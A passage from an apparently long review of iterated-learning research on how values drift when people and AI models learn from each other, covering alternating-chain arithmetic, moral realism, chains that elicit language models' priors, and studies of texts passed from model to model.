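person = [*w*H(1 − *w*M) × 70 + (1 − *w*H) × 30] / (1 − *w*H*w*M)

So after the human step, the model's prior counts for *w*H(1 − *w*M) / (1 − *w*H*w*M) of the result, and people's prior counts for the rest.

Suppose people take most of their position from the model, with *w*H = 0.9, and the model takes half of its position from people, with *w*M = 0.5. The model's share is then 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, and people settle at 62.7. A person who starts at 30 moves to 48 after one cycle, 56.1 after two and 59.7 after three. Each cycle multiplies the distance from the end point by *w*H*w*M, or 0.45.

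| Weight people put on what they receive | Weight the model puts on what it receives | Model's share after the human step | People settle at | Model settles at | Distance left after each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 62.7 | 66.4 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9% | 33.6 | 37.3 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 47% | 48.9 | 51.1 | 81% |

Swapping the weights almost reverses the outcome. If both weights are 0.9, the position settles about midway between people's prior and the model's, as it did for Ferdinand and Zuidema's equally firm learners. The model's share is 47% rather than 50% only because it is measured just after people's turn, which pulls the position slightly toward their prior.

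A model can give people's views heavy weight and still largely determine the outcome. With *w*M = 0.9, the model takes only a tenth of its position from its own prior at each turn. But if people take only a hundredth of theirs from their own prior, with *w*H = 0.99, the model's share is 91%. When both weights are close to 1, the outcome depends on the ratio of 1 − *w*M to 1 − *w*H. A developer who tested only how well a model followed its users' values couldn't predict the outcome, because it also depends on how closely users follow the model.

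More communication doesn't solve this. Suppose people's prior is worth one piece of data and the model's is worth nine. If each side passes one piece per turn, people settle at 48.9 and the model at 67.9. With nine pieces, which gives the weights in the first row of the table, they settle at 62.7 and 66.4, and with 90 pieces at 65.6 and 66.0. Going from one piece to 90 moves people almost 17 points and the model less than two. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, a wider bottleneck also made the strongly biased learners more dominant.

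The formula describes the average of many chains, and any single chain would vary around that average. It also assumes that people's prior is 30 at every turn, which makes sense if a new person takes each turn. Someone who talks to the same model every week may instead keep her changed view and start the next conversation from there, while the model starts again from 70. If she stayed as easy to move as before, then with the weights 0.9 and 0.5 she would reach 68 after five conversations and eventually 70, because nothing would pull her back toward 30. She would probably become harder to move as her experience grew, and experiments would need to measure how much weight people actually give to an AI's opinions.

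### Evidence from outside the chain

So far, people have learned only from the model. Suppose instead that 20% of what they hear comes from a source fixed at 30. With the weights 0.9 and 0.5, people settle at 52.5 instead of 62.7. If half of what they hear comes from that source, they settle at 41.6.

The outside source has to be independent of the loop to help much. If people got that 20% from friends who talked to the same model and had drifted just as far, they would settle at 61.3, barely better than with no outside source. A person who checks a model's advice with five friends may therefore get less independent confirmation than she thinks if they use the same model.

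An independent source also pulls people toward its own position. With a 20% share, a source at 10 would bring them to 46.9. A source at 90 would bring them to 69.4, which is further from their own prior than the model alone would take them.

In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) proved a related result for languages. They dropped Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that the events people talk about give a learner no information about which language is correct. For example, if a language has separate words for large and small things, a learner who sees a world with only very large and very small things will find that language more plausible, even before anyone speaks.

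If *Q*(*x*) is how often the world presents a set of events *x*, the long-run probability of a language *h* is approximately

Σ *P*(*h* | *x*) × *Q*(*x*), summed over all possible sets of events

This is what a learner would believe, on average, after seeing a typical sample of the world. If she sees none of it, the formula reduces to the prior, and the more she sees, the more the world influences her belief. The proof assumes each learner's sample is reasonably representative, so it would not cover people who saw only unusual cases.

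Perfors and Navarro tested this with 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The first person in each chain learned a random three-letter word for every square, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. In one condition the squares fell into a group of large squares and a group of small ones, in another into a dark group and a light group, and in a third both size and shade varied smoothly. They ran two chains of 20 people for each condition.

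The words came to separate large squares from small ones when the squares differed sharply in size, and dark from light when they differed sharply in shade. The match with the expected grouping averaged about 0.7 in both of these conditions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. In the smooth condition, the words matched neither grouping. Each condition had only two chains, but the contrast is large and goes in the predicted direction.

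A chain of this kind reflects the world but doesn't build up knowledge of it, because the formula contains only one learner's sample, however many learners came before her. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, studied when knowledge does build up. In their model, each learner starts with a belief received from an earlier learner, observes the world once, and passes on her updated belief, including how certain she is. If nothing were lost in transmission, the last learner would know as much as someone who had made every observation herself.

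Prystawski and colleagues limited how much information could pass between generations and looked at the twentieth. Below about seven bits (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), later learners did worse than the first one. The beliefs they received were so garbled that they would have done better starting from scratch. With somewhat more information, successive generations improved for a while and then stopped improving. Above about ten bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication.

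These thresholds come from one small task and do not apply to values. But a click that marks one of two answers as better carries at most one bit, though developers can partly make up for this by pooling millions of clicks. A user who explains what happened when she followed a model's advice gives the model much more to learn from than a single click does.

### Preserving a value by teaching more

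Chazelle and Wang asked whether a chain could keep its original value without outside evidence. At each handover, the learner's prior moves the value a fraction of the way toward the prior mean. If the fraction stays the same, the original value eventually disappears. If each learner receives more data than the one before, the fraction shrinks, and if it shrinks fast enough, the value settles short of the prior mean.

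Suppose every learner has the same prior, worth one piece of data, and receives nine pieces. After ten handovers, 35% of the original distance from the prior is left, and after fifty, about 0.5%. Now suppose the number of pieces grows as the square of the learner's place in the chain, so that the first learner receives nine, the second 36 and the third 81. The distance then never falls below about 84% of the original.

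Chazelle and Wang proved that much slower growth is enough. When the learners infer a position on a scale, the amount of data has to grow only slightly faster than the number of handovers. When they choose from a fixed list of hypotheses, it can grow in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

Growth close to logarithmic is also enough on a scale if each learner picks a teacher at random from everyone earlier in the chain, including the first, because early teachers have lost less of the original value. People do something like this when they read a nineteenth-century novel, whose writer was not influenced by any AI model. Developers can give a model the same opportunity by keeping older human writing in its training data.

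In an alternating chain, the stronger prior would still dominate unless the data kept growing in both directions. A single large increase would not be enough, as happened when 90 pieces of data replaced nine and the stronger prior still dominated.

The method has two drawbacks as a way to protect human values. It preserves whatever value the chain started with, even a bad one. When the chain starts with a mixture of hypotheses, Chazelle and Wang can keep the chain among those hypotheses but cannot preserve their proportions. A society in which 70% of people put kindness first and 30% put honesty first could keep both values but lose the 70/30 split.

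### Choosing whom to trust

People can choose whom to learn from instead of learning from whoever comes before them. They can ignore a model that offends them or switch to one they find more agreeable. Perfors and Navarro (2019), in *Why do echo chambers form?*, simulated groups of 6 or 18 learners who made this choice. Learners came to trust others whose statements fit their own beliefs. When initial disagreements were large, the groups usually split into camps that trusted only their own members, even though every learner reasoned correctly from what they knew.

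When learners avoided the contested subject, trust recovered but they ended up further apart on it, because they no longer corrected one another. A shared source of evidence worked much better. When 2% of the data came from a source that everyone trusted completely, many of the groups came to agree, and at 4% the camps disappeared.

In earlier simulations by other researchers, access to the truth did not help much. Perfors and Navarro think this was because the learners either looked only for evidence about what they already believed or did not trust the source. The 4% figure therefore depends on everyone trusting the source, which is hard to imagine on most moral questions. It also depends on there being a truth to report, and Perfors and Navarro note that in some matters, such as language, the truth is whatever people agree on.

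### What could count as evidence about values

Philosophers disagree about whether morality is like language in this respect. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, so a source outside the chain can be right or wrong about them. Anti-realists deny this, and many think moral judgements express or depend on people's attitudes, which leaves nothing beyond those attitudes for a source to be right about. The dispute affects what could keep values in the loop from drifting, because people can learn from more than one another's opinions, including the consequences of their actions, arguments, and their own moral experience.

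Consequences look the most like ordinary evidence. Suppose a man follows a model's advice and tells his dying father the truth about his illness. He then sees whether his father is relieved or distressed, and a model doesn't determine which. A realist can treat the reaction as evidence about whether telling the truth was right. An anti-realist will answer that distress counts against honesty only for someone who already cares about distress. But most people care about it, and many everyday disagreements over whether to be honest or kind are about what will happen if someone speaks plainly. Both sides can therefore accept that consequences add information that did not come from the chain.

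The loop can still affect how people interpret events that come from outside it. If the man has learned from the model to value candour highly, he may see his father's distress as justified by the value of candour, where he would once have seen it as proof of a mistake.

Arguments are harder to classify. If someone believes that lying is always wrong and also that she should lie to protect a refugee, her beliefs conflict whether or not anyone has pointed it out. A realist may hope that working through such conflicts will let people recover a truth that the chain had lost. An anti-realist can value the same work because it shows people which of their attitudes they can hold together and still endorse. Either way, an argument needs premises, and people may have got those from the chain. The model may also have selected which arguments they hear. One advantage of an argument over an opinion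 is that a person can check whether the conclusion follows without trusting whoever offered it.

The sharpest disagreement is over moral experience, such as the immediate sense that an act is cruel. Some realists treat this sense like perception, as fallible evidence that the act is wrong. An anti-realist may reply that the feeling comes from upbringing and evolution, so it is already part of the person's prior, and treating it as evidence too would count it twice. Realists can answer that eyesight also comes from evolution, and that this is no reason to doubt that trees exist. The anti-realist responds that trees help explain why people see them, while upbringing and evolution may fully explain moral feelings without moral facts. Much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

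Whether there is a moral truth affects how one should judge a drift in values. If there is one and it lies near 70 on the scale, people who move from 30 to 62.7 have improved, just as the Americans improved by following the Australians. An anti-realist can't measure the drift against such a truth, but she can still ask whether people would approve of the change if they understood how it came about. She can also object if the only cause was that the model's values were harder to change than theirs.

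The arithmetic of outside evidence is the same under either view, since it requires only a source that the loop does not change and that people give some weight to. Careful attention to consequences could be such a source, and so could a sacred text or a written constitution that nobody revises. Such a text would stabilize people's values just as much if it were wrong.

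## Language model priors revealed by repeated guessing

Predicting where an alternating chain would settle requires knowing the model's prior, and a model's own description of its leanings may be wrong. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) instead uses the convergence theorem to measure the prior. If a chain of identical learners ends up reflecting their prior, a researcher can use the same model in every position and treat the chain's last answers as samples from that prior.

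### Guessing how long a man will live

In one task, the researchers told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he might reach. In their example, the first man is 20 and the model predicts that he will live to 65. A computer then picks 51 at random from the numbers 1 to 65. The next prompt mentions only a man of 51, and the model predicts 78. The computer picks 32 from the numbers up to 78, the model predicts 89, and the process repeats.

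The model infers a hypothesis, the lifespan, from the data, but the computer does the other half of a learner's job by randomly drawing the next data. This random draw is the bottleneck. An age of 32 reveals little about the previous prediction of 78, so the model has to rely on what it already expects. Because its parameters never change, the experiment tests the conversation route in the value loop, not training.

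Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, using a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 1, so the model gave each answer with the probability it had computed for it. At a temperature of 0, it would always give the most likely answer. The lifespan answers settled after two rounds and the cake-baking times after three, but film earnings took 11 of the 12 rounds.

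### How well the answers matched people's

Psychologists had already run most of these tasks with chains of people. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, baking times and the length of poems, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's. The full distributions sometimes differed, and Zhu and Griffiths note that GPT-4's were often less variable. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's estimates were more accurate. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because they had the human results only as published graphs.

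A task about causes allowed a stricter test. GPT-4 read how often a gene switched on in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 unexposed fragments, then estimated the strength of the protein's effect. The researchers used the prior from these chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions with different numbers of fragments. When the protein switched the gene on, the typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.21 for a prior that treated every strength as equally likely. When the protein switched the gene off, the chains' prior had a slightly larger error, 0.27 against 0.26, though its predictions correlated better with the answers. The chains revealed a real preference in the model, but knowing it was only slightly more useful than assuming no preference.

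The method can also produce an answer where a direct question fails. Asked directly when superhuman AI would arrive, GPT-4 mostly apologised or gave a broad range of dates, while the chains gave a median of 2042. This median may not reflect a prior, because the theorem applies only if the model's assumptions about how the data were generated match the actual procedure. Each prompt gave GPT-4 a year by which AI might reach human level, and the computer had chosen that year uniformly at random between 2024 and the model's previous answer. There is little reason to think GPT-4 assumed the year was chosen this way.

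In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the next hundred, and its chains drifted toward all heads or all tails. Zhu and Griffiths compared this with human chains that had also gone to extremes, but the people in those chains were choosing between two made-up words. When Reali and Griffiths used coin flips instead, nine in ten human chains moved toward an even split. So GPT-4 either had a very strange prior for coins or was not sampling from a posterior at all.

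### Copying that looks like a prior

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, worked out what would happen if a model had no prior expectations about coins and copied the proportion it saw. After four heads in ten flips, it predicts 40 heads in a hundred. The computer then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, which might give three heads or six. The count keeps changing until it reaches zero or ten, then stays there because the model predicts that every later flip will be the same.

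The count doesn't drift up or down on average, so a chain that starts with four heads has a 40% chance of ending at all heads. Across many chains, the answers cluster at both extremes, as GPT-4's did. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

They address this by starting chains from different points. If a model samples from a posterior, its chains should all end in the same distribution, whereas a copier's chains still depend on where they started. They tested six models, all at temperature 1. GPT-4o mini behaved like a copier. Chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around an even split from any start, much as people's do. Llama 3.1 70B's chains also didn't depend on the start, but they settled on low numbers of heads.

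Even if a model's chains end in the same place from every start, that place may not reflect what the model believes. GPT-4o's chains always ended at all heads, wherever they started, but Cui and Yu do not think the model believed that coins always land heads. It apparently avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only place where a chain could get stuck.

The lifespan result was more robust. All six models converged on similar distributions wherever the chains began. A learner with no prior would predict that a man of 51 dies at 51, because the shorter his life, the more likely we are to meet him at exactly that age. The models did not predict this, so they were using background knowledge.

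The models may still not have been sampling. Suppose a model expects 30% of men to die at 60 and 70% at 80. For a man of 50, Bayes' rule gives 36% and 64%. A model that samples will guess 60 about a third of the time, but one that always picks the most likely answer will guess 80 every time, and its chain will make it look as if the model expects nobody to die at 60. GPT-4's narrow distributions could have come from favoring the most likely answer in this way rather than from firmer expectations.

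### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

More direct tests of whether language models learn as Bayesians have reached different conclusions. A Bayesian learner's prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more piece of data, weighted by how likely it thinks each piece is. Otherwise it could already foresee which way it would change its mind. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property and concluded that models learning from a prompt are not Bayesian. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often began with poor expectations about a coin but then updated broadly in line with Bayes' rule. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias, so a user's examples may sometimes influence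 a model more than instructions do.

The two results are compatible if models follow the rule roughly, but a chain can settle even when they don't. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) describes a chain in which a model repeatedly guesses one fact about an imaginary cat from the others, such as its coat from its breed and age. The model's guesses of coat from breed and of breed from coat may not fit any single population of cats. The chain still has exactly one stationary distribution, as long as every answer always remains possible, but that distribution is a compromise between inconsistent guesses. It can also depend on whether the researcher asks about the facts in a fixed or random order. A model whose moral judgements contradict one another could therefore produce a stable "prior" that matches none of them.

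Temperature also affects where chains end up. In the earlier example, learners have a 70% prior for kindness and advice misleads one time in ten. At temperature 1, 70% of chains end up at kindness. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds before the learner chooses, which lowers the share to 62%, and at 0 it is 50%. If advice misleads four times in ten, the same reductions in temperature instead raise the share from 70% to 83% and then 100%. A company could therefore change where a chain ends by changing one setting, without retraining the model. Zhu and Griffiths kept the temperature at 1, as did Cui and Yu, so their experiments can't show how large the effect is in practice.

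In the causal task, wording seems to matter little, since GPT-4's priors still resembled people's when Zhu and Griffiths replaced genes with pencils, medicines, dogs and psychics. The choice of model made more difference in the cake task, which jschrier reran in June 2024 in *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling*. GPT-4 Turbo's answers clustered around 30 minutes, as in the original, while GPT-4o's also clustered around 45 and 60. Asking GPT-4o directly, without saying how long the cake had been in the oven, gave a different distribution again.

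### Where a model's prior comes from

Even if a chain recovers a model's prior, that prior combines three influences. The model's architecture and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others. Its pretraining text contains people's opinions and habits. Later tuning, in which developers train the model on chosen examples, ratings or written principles, changes how it answers. A chain of prompts runs on the finished model, so it measures all three together, along with any effect of the prompt itself.

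The source of a model's leaning matters for the value loop. If a model favours honesty because its pretraining text does, it pulls people back toward what earlier writers thought, though those writers were not representative of humanity. If it favours honesty because of tuning, a developer chose that leaning and can change it for every user at once in the next version. If the leaning comes from the architecture or training method, nobody held or chose it.

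A chain of prompts also gives little evidence of how the next model will learn from new pretraining text. That model starts without the old one's knowledge, so its prior depends on its architecture, its training method and the rest of its training text.

Researchers can partly separate the sources of a model's priors by comparing a chain's output with the training text. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), the forerunner of this work, did this for BERT, an early language model that learned to fill in missing words. The researchers hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence, let BERT replace it, and repeated this many thousands of times. Word frequency rankings in the resulting sentences and in BERT's training text had a correlation of 0.75. Compared with the training text, the chain produced slightly more nouns and fewer verbs,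 and its sentences were a little simpler. Since BERT had not been tuned as chatbots are, most of what the chain recovered must have come from the text, and the simpler sentences may have come from how BERT learns.

Their chains sometimes got stuck on phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", where changing any single word spoils the rest, so the researchers occasionally had to restart them. The sentences also lost some sense. More than a thousand people rated them for naturalness, and even short ones scored about 10 points lower out of 100 than sentences from Wikipedia.

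Choi and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B from before and after instruction tuning by asking each for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. Tuning had introduced a bias toward some numbers, and repeated guessing did not remove it.

Tuning can also bring a model closer to people. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, followed Olmo 2 32B through training and found that its use of English colour words moved closer to English speakers' mostly during instruction tuning, and only slightly during pretraining. Tuning data also come partly from people, so a prior that tuning instils can resemble theirs.

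Imel and Zaslavsky then ran chains on four larger models, copying an earlier experiment with people. Each prompt gave a model made-up names for some colours, which were written as numbers and not identified as colours. The model named all 330 colours in a standard set, and a sample of its answers went into the next prompt. Random vocabularies became orderly within about four rounds and came to resemble those of real languages. Gemini 2.0 produced systems as varied in complexity as people's, but Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 ended with simpler ones. If models treated moral distinctions the same way, several of them would erase distinctions that a chain of people would keep. The researchers leave open whether the tendency towards simpler systems comes from the training data, the tuning or the size of the models.

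### Measuring a moral prior

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a chain that measures a language model's moral or political prior. One obstacle may be that models avoid such subjects. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4 typically would not predict political outcomes such as who would win an election.

In the closest work, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) showed a model two computer-generated faces that differed in one feature and asked which looked more trustworthy. They carried the chosen face into the next comparison and varied another feature. They ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each trait, including "criminal" and "hardworking", on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. Across faces and other kinds of image, they found familiar biases and unexpected ones that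 direct questions did not reveal. The idea builds on *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, in which Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) found such chains more efficient than asking a model directly.

These chains also assume that a model chooses faces in proportion to how highly it rates them. If it always picked the higher-rated face, the chain would converge on one ideal face and wouldn't show the range the model rates as acceptable. A model's idea of what a trustworthy person looks like is also a social prejudice, which doesn't show how much weight the model gives to trustworthiness.

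An experiment on values could adapt the coin task. The prompt might read: "Counsellors whose judgement you trust reviewed ten cases in which someone could tell a friend a painful truth or spare the friend's feelings. They judged that telling the truth was right in seven. In how many of 100 similar cases would it be right? Answer with one number." If the model answers 62, a computer draws ten new verdicts, each with a 62% chance of favouring the truth. Only the number of new verdicts favouring the truth goes into the next prompt.

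To detect copying, the researcher would start a hundred chains with one verdict in ten favoring the truth and another hundred with nine in ten. A model that only copies would eventually settle on "always tell the truth" in about 10% of the first hundred chains and 90% of the second. In half the chains, the researcher should instead ask when sparing the friend's feelings would be right, because a real leaning should survive the change of wording. The researcher should also vary the temperature, run an open model before and after tuning, and report refusals. In the cake experiment, 14 of GPT-4o's 100 chains failed to end in a usable number, and on moral questions the missing answers might well be skewed toward one side.

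People would answer the same questions in their own chains. Conservatives and liberals should have separate chains, because their priors may differ. The analysis can also use the early rounds. Bravo-Hermsdorff estimated people's priors by fitting a model to every pair of evidence and response, rather than using only the last answers.

Such pairs would also show how strongly each learner responds to evidence. Suppose the model answers 54 when three of ten verdicts are for the truth and 66 when seven are. Its answer rises by 12 points when the evidence rises by 40, so it gives the evidence a weight of 0.3. Its prior mean is then about 64, and its prior is worth about 23 cases. If people answered 34 and 58, their weight would be 0.6 and their prior mean 40. With these invented numbers, the formula for an alternating chain predicts that people would settle at about 52, roughly halfway between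 their own prior mean and the model's. This assumes that people trust an AI model as much as they trust the counsellors. To test that, half of them should be told that the verdicts came from an AI.

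## Texts passed from model to model

In the chains of repeated guessing, each step passed only a number to the next. People and AI models mostly exchange prose, which can lose its expressions of doubt, its tone or its moral point even when the subject stays the same. To see what survives, researchers have run chains like Bartlett's in which every participant is a model and whole texts are passed on.

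Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started with 20 texts by human writers. They gave each text to a model with one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write something new, or continue it. A fresh copy of the same model then received the output with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They tested six models from three companies and ran five chains for every combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800 chains.

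Software scored every text on four properties. Toxicity was the probability that the language was rude or disrespectful, and positivity was the text's emotional tone on a scale from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the number of years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters.

### Estimating an attractor

For each model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

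final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

The slope, *s*, is the share of an initial difference between two texts that remains after 50 steps. If the final texts went through another 50 steps, the same line should apply again. As long as *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating this brings every text toward the one score that the line leaves unchanged. That score is the attractor's position, and its strength is the share of the initial difference that disappears:

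position = *I* / (1 − *s*)

strength = 1 − *s*

If *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after 50 steps, 0.34 after 100 and 0.44 after 150.

The alternating chain follows the same arithmetic, since each of its cycles also leaves a fixed share of the distance. But this method doesn't assume that a model has a prior. It tracks how a property of the text changes, whatever the cause. As a check, Perez and colleagues estimated the attractors from the first ten steps alone, compared them with the texts at step 50, and judged by eye that the predictions held up.

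An attractor's strength measures how little the starting text matters, not how closely the chains agree. If every chain ended at a random score unrelated to its start, the slope would be zero and the strength would be 1. The method also gives only one position, even when the texts form two clusters. Positivity scores split this way with both Llama 3 models, so the estimated attractor could lie between the clusters, where few texts end up.

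### Freer instructions, stronger pull

Every combination had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Another experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed gave the same result. Raising one model's temperature also strengthened the pull in the two more constrained tasks, perhaps because it loosened the constraint.

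A user's request therefore partly determines how much weight a model gives to what it receives. Someone who asks a model to tidy up a letter about a family quarrel will probably get back a letter that keeps most of her position. If she asks the model what to write, its tendencies can influence the letter much more.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Whatever the starting text, toxicity soon fell close to zero. Perez and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with their untuned versions and found that tuning seemed to strengthen the attractor but hardly moved it. The untuned models already drifted toward inoffensive language, possibly because developers had filtered their training text.

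A model's first output was a poor predictor of its outputs later in a chain. When the task was to write a text inspired by another, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who tested only single answers could choose the wrong model for a system in which models receive one another's outputs.

Toxicity is the closest of the four properties to a value, but it is still a property of wording, and a polite text can recommend something cruel.

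### Biases that models share with people

To learn which details of a story survive, Acerbi and Stubbersfield took material from five earlier experiments with chains of people and had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3, summarise it three times in succession. They ran five chains for each text and reported the results in 2023 in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*.

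ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. In a story about a married couple, it kept more details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking for her husband's boss, than details that did not, such as her going out for drinks with friends. It also kept more negative events than positive ones, and more about people's relationships than about the weather or a missed lecture. The summaries mostly presented an ambiguous act, in which a character was seen to "take an old woman's bag", as a bad one.

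The advantage was about 6 percentage points for stereotypical details, 12 for negative events, and 32 for social information. It was largest, at 52 points, for warnings of danger in a product report, such as a shoe strap that could cause a sprained ankle. In two invented creation myths, ChatGPT also favoured biologically strange events, such as hairs turning into spiders, as people had.

In the human chains, details that went against the stereotype survived better than stereotypical ones at first and worse only later, whereas ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical ones from the first summary. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the model's biases come from its training text, which consists largely of things that people found worth repeating.

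A bias that people and models share is a particular problem for the value loop, because neither side corrects it. In the formula for an alternating chain, if people and the model have the same prior mean, the chain settles there whatever weight each gives the other. An observer with the same bias might also miss the problem, since the model's summaries would look natural to them.

### One hundred passes

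In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After 100 passes, a final copy rewrote the text for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each starting text and studied five kinds of content.

The first was an invented news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, containing 26 facts, quotations and qualifications. On average, about nine of the 26 remained at the end, and the story shrank from 195 words to about 50. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 passes, and the last rewriting restored almost nothing. The city's name remained in every chain, but hedges and claims typically disappeared after one pass.

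To test what happens to expressed certainty, the researchers wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so a reader at the end could no longer tell how sure the original writer had been. The gap between the more tentative half and the more confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. By the measure of Perez and colleagues, this would be an attractor with a strength of about 0.9.

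Passing texts from model to model also removed much of the disagreement in them. A text on data privacy began with three perspectives and a statement that each involved trade-offs. After 100 passes, an average of 0.91 perspectives remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. Lists of principles and frameworks replaced phrases such as "some observers suggest". The texts came to present a dispute between people as a problem with a structure to learn, though they did not become much more partisan.

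In two political debates, over apartment buildings and a controversial campus speaker, the arguments that people most readily think of kept about 25% of their content, while less obvious ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. When each argument was passed on alone, the more obvious ones had little or no advantage. The less obvious arguments therefore seem to have been lost mostly because they competed with others for space. A moral consideration that few people raise unprompted could disappear in the same way, even if no model is biased against it.

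Emotional posts about changing jobs became calmer, and the most intense ones calmed the most. After 100 passes, a model acting as judge still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry posts as angry. But only 4% of the posts expressing disgust, which the researchers had written as moral condemnation of an employer, still expressed it, and most expressed hope instead.

The final rewrite for a human reader then changed more than the previous hundred passes had. The share of anxious posts that remained anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that remained angry fell from 94% to 59%, mostly because they became hopeful. The instruction didn't ask for optimism, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader brought out the model's training to be helpful. This step matters most for the value loop because it produces the text people read.

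These results seem to conflict with ChatGPT's preference for negative events, but a summary can keep a bad event and describe it cheerfully. The studies also used different models and instructions. Asking for "the important parts" may lead a model to drop hedges and minor arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested only one model with one instruction, so they cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the model's own tendencies.

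### How readers judged the result

For each kind of content, about 200 people read either the original or a version that had gone through the whole chain.

| What the researchers measured | Original | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about the library story answered correctly | 81% | 42% |
| Credibility of the tentative sweetener text (1–7) | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Credibility of the confident sweetener text (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
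| Privacy text presents several perspectives fairly (1–7) | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Campus text presents both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Mild emotional post feels genuine (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Intense emotional post feels genuine (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Support for hosting the campus speaker (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Readers noticed some of the damage. They found the emotional posts less genuine, the debates less balanced and the library story less informative. But they could not tell exactly what was missing, and only 1% correctly identified the councilman who had opposed the library plan.

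The rise in credibility is the most worrying result, but it comes only from the sweetener texts. The researchers wrote the originals to sound extreme, so almost any editing toward a normal tone might have made them more believable. The result doesn't show that chains of models make ordinary writing more persuasive.

Readers' support for the library plan and for hosting the speaker did not differ reliably between the groups, although those who read the transmitted campus text were less confident in their position and considered safety more important. One altered text was evidently not enough to change most people's minds on these questions, but reading such texts every day for years could have a different effect.

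### When the values in a text change

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, asked GPT-3 to summarise texts that take a moral or political position. The texts were laws, speeches and books from several countries, many of them chosen because they conflict with common American views. GPT-3 summarised each text three to five times, each time from the original.

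In almost every batch, at least one summary changed the values of the original text, often toward views that surveys find to be common in the United States. Part of Australia's firearms law became a warning about lost freedom, and a 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel defended admitting refugees became an argument for limiting immigration. Summaries of some texts, including a speech by Tarana Burke, the founder of the #MeToo movement, preserved the original values.

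The evidence is informal, because the researchers picked the texts and judged the changes themselves. Some outputs were simply failures of comprehension, such as a badly garbled account of Lithuanian history, but poor comprehension may partly explain the changes. A model that understands little of an unfamiliar text has to fill the gaps with what it already expects, and over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English.

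Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reexamined the raw data and presents it as a historical record of a model with very little alignment training. She adds that the model better preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents, and suggests that wording negotiated among many countries may resist change. That would be useful to anyone drafting principles for AI, but the evidence comes from only a handful of texts. The 2022 paper also reported that GPT-3 changed a UN passage on women's reproductive choices into one opposing abortion.

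Newer studies find much less movement. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 simulated people from answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Each had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression values. Three models played these characters in nearly 4,000 conversations on topics such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers, carrying a summary of each conversation into the next.

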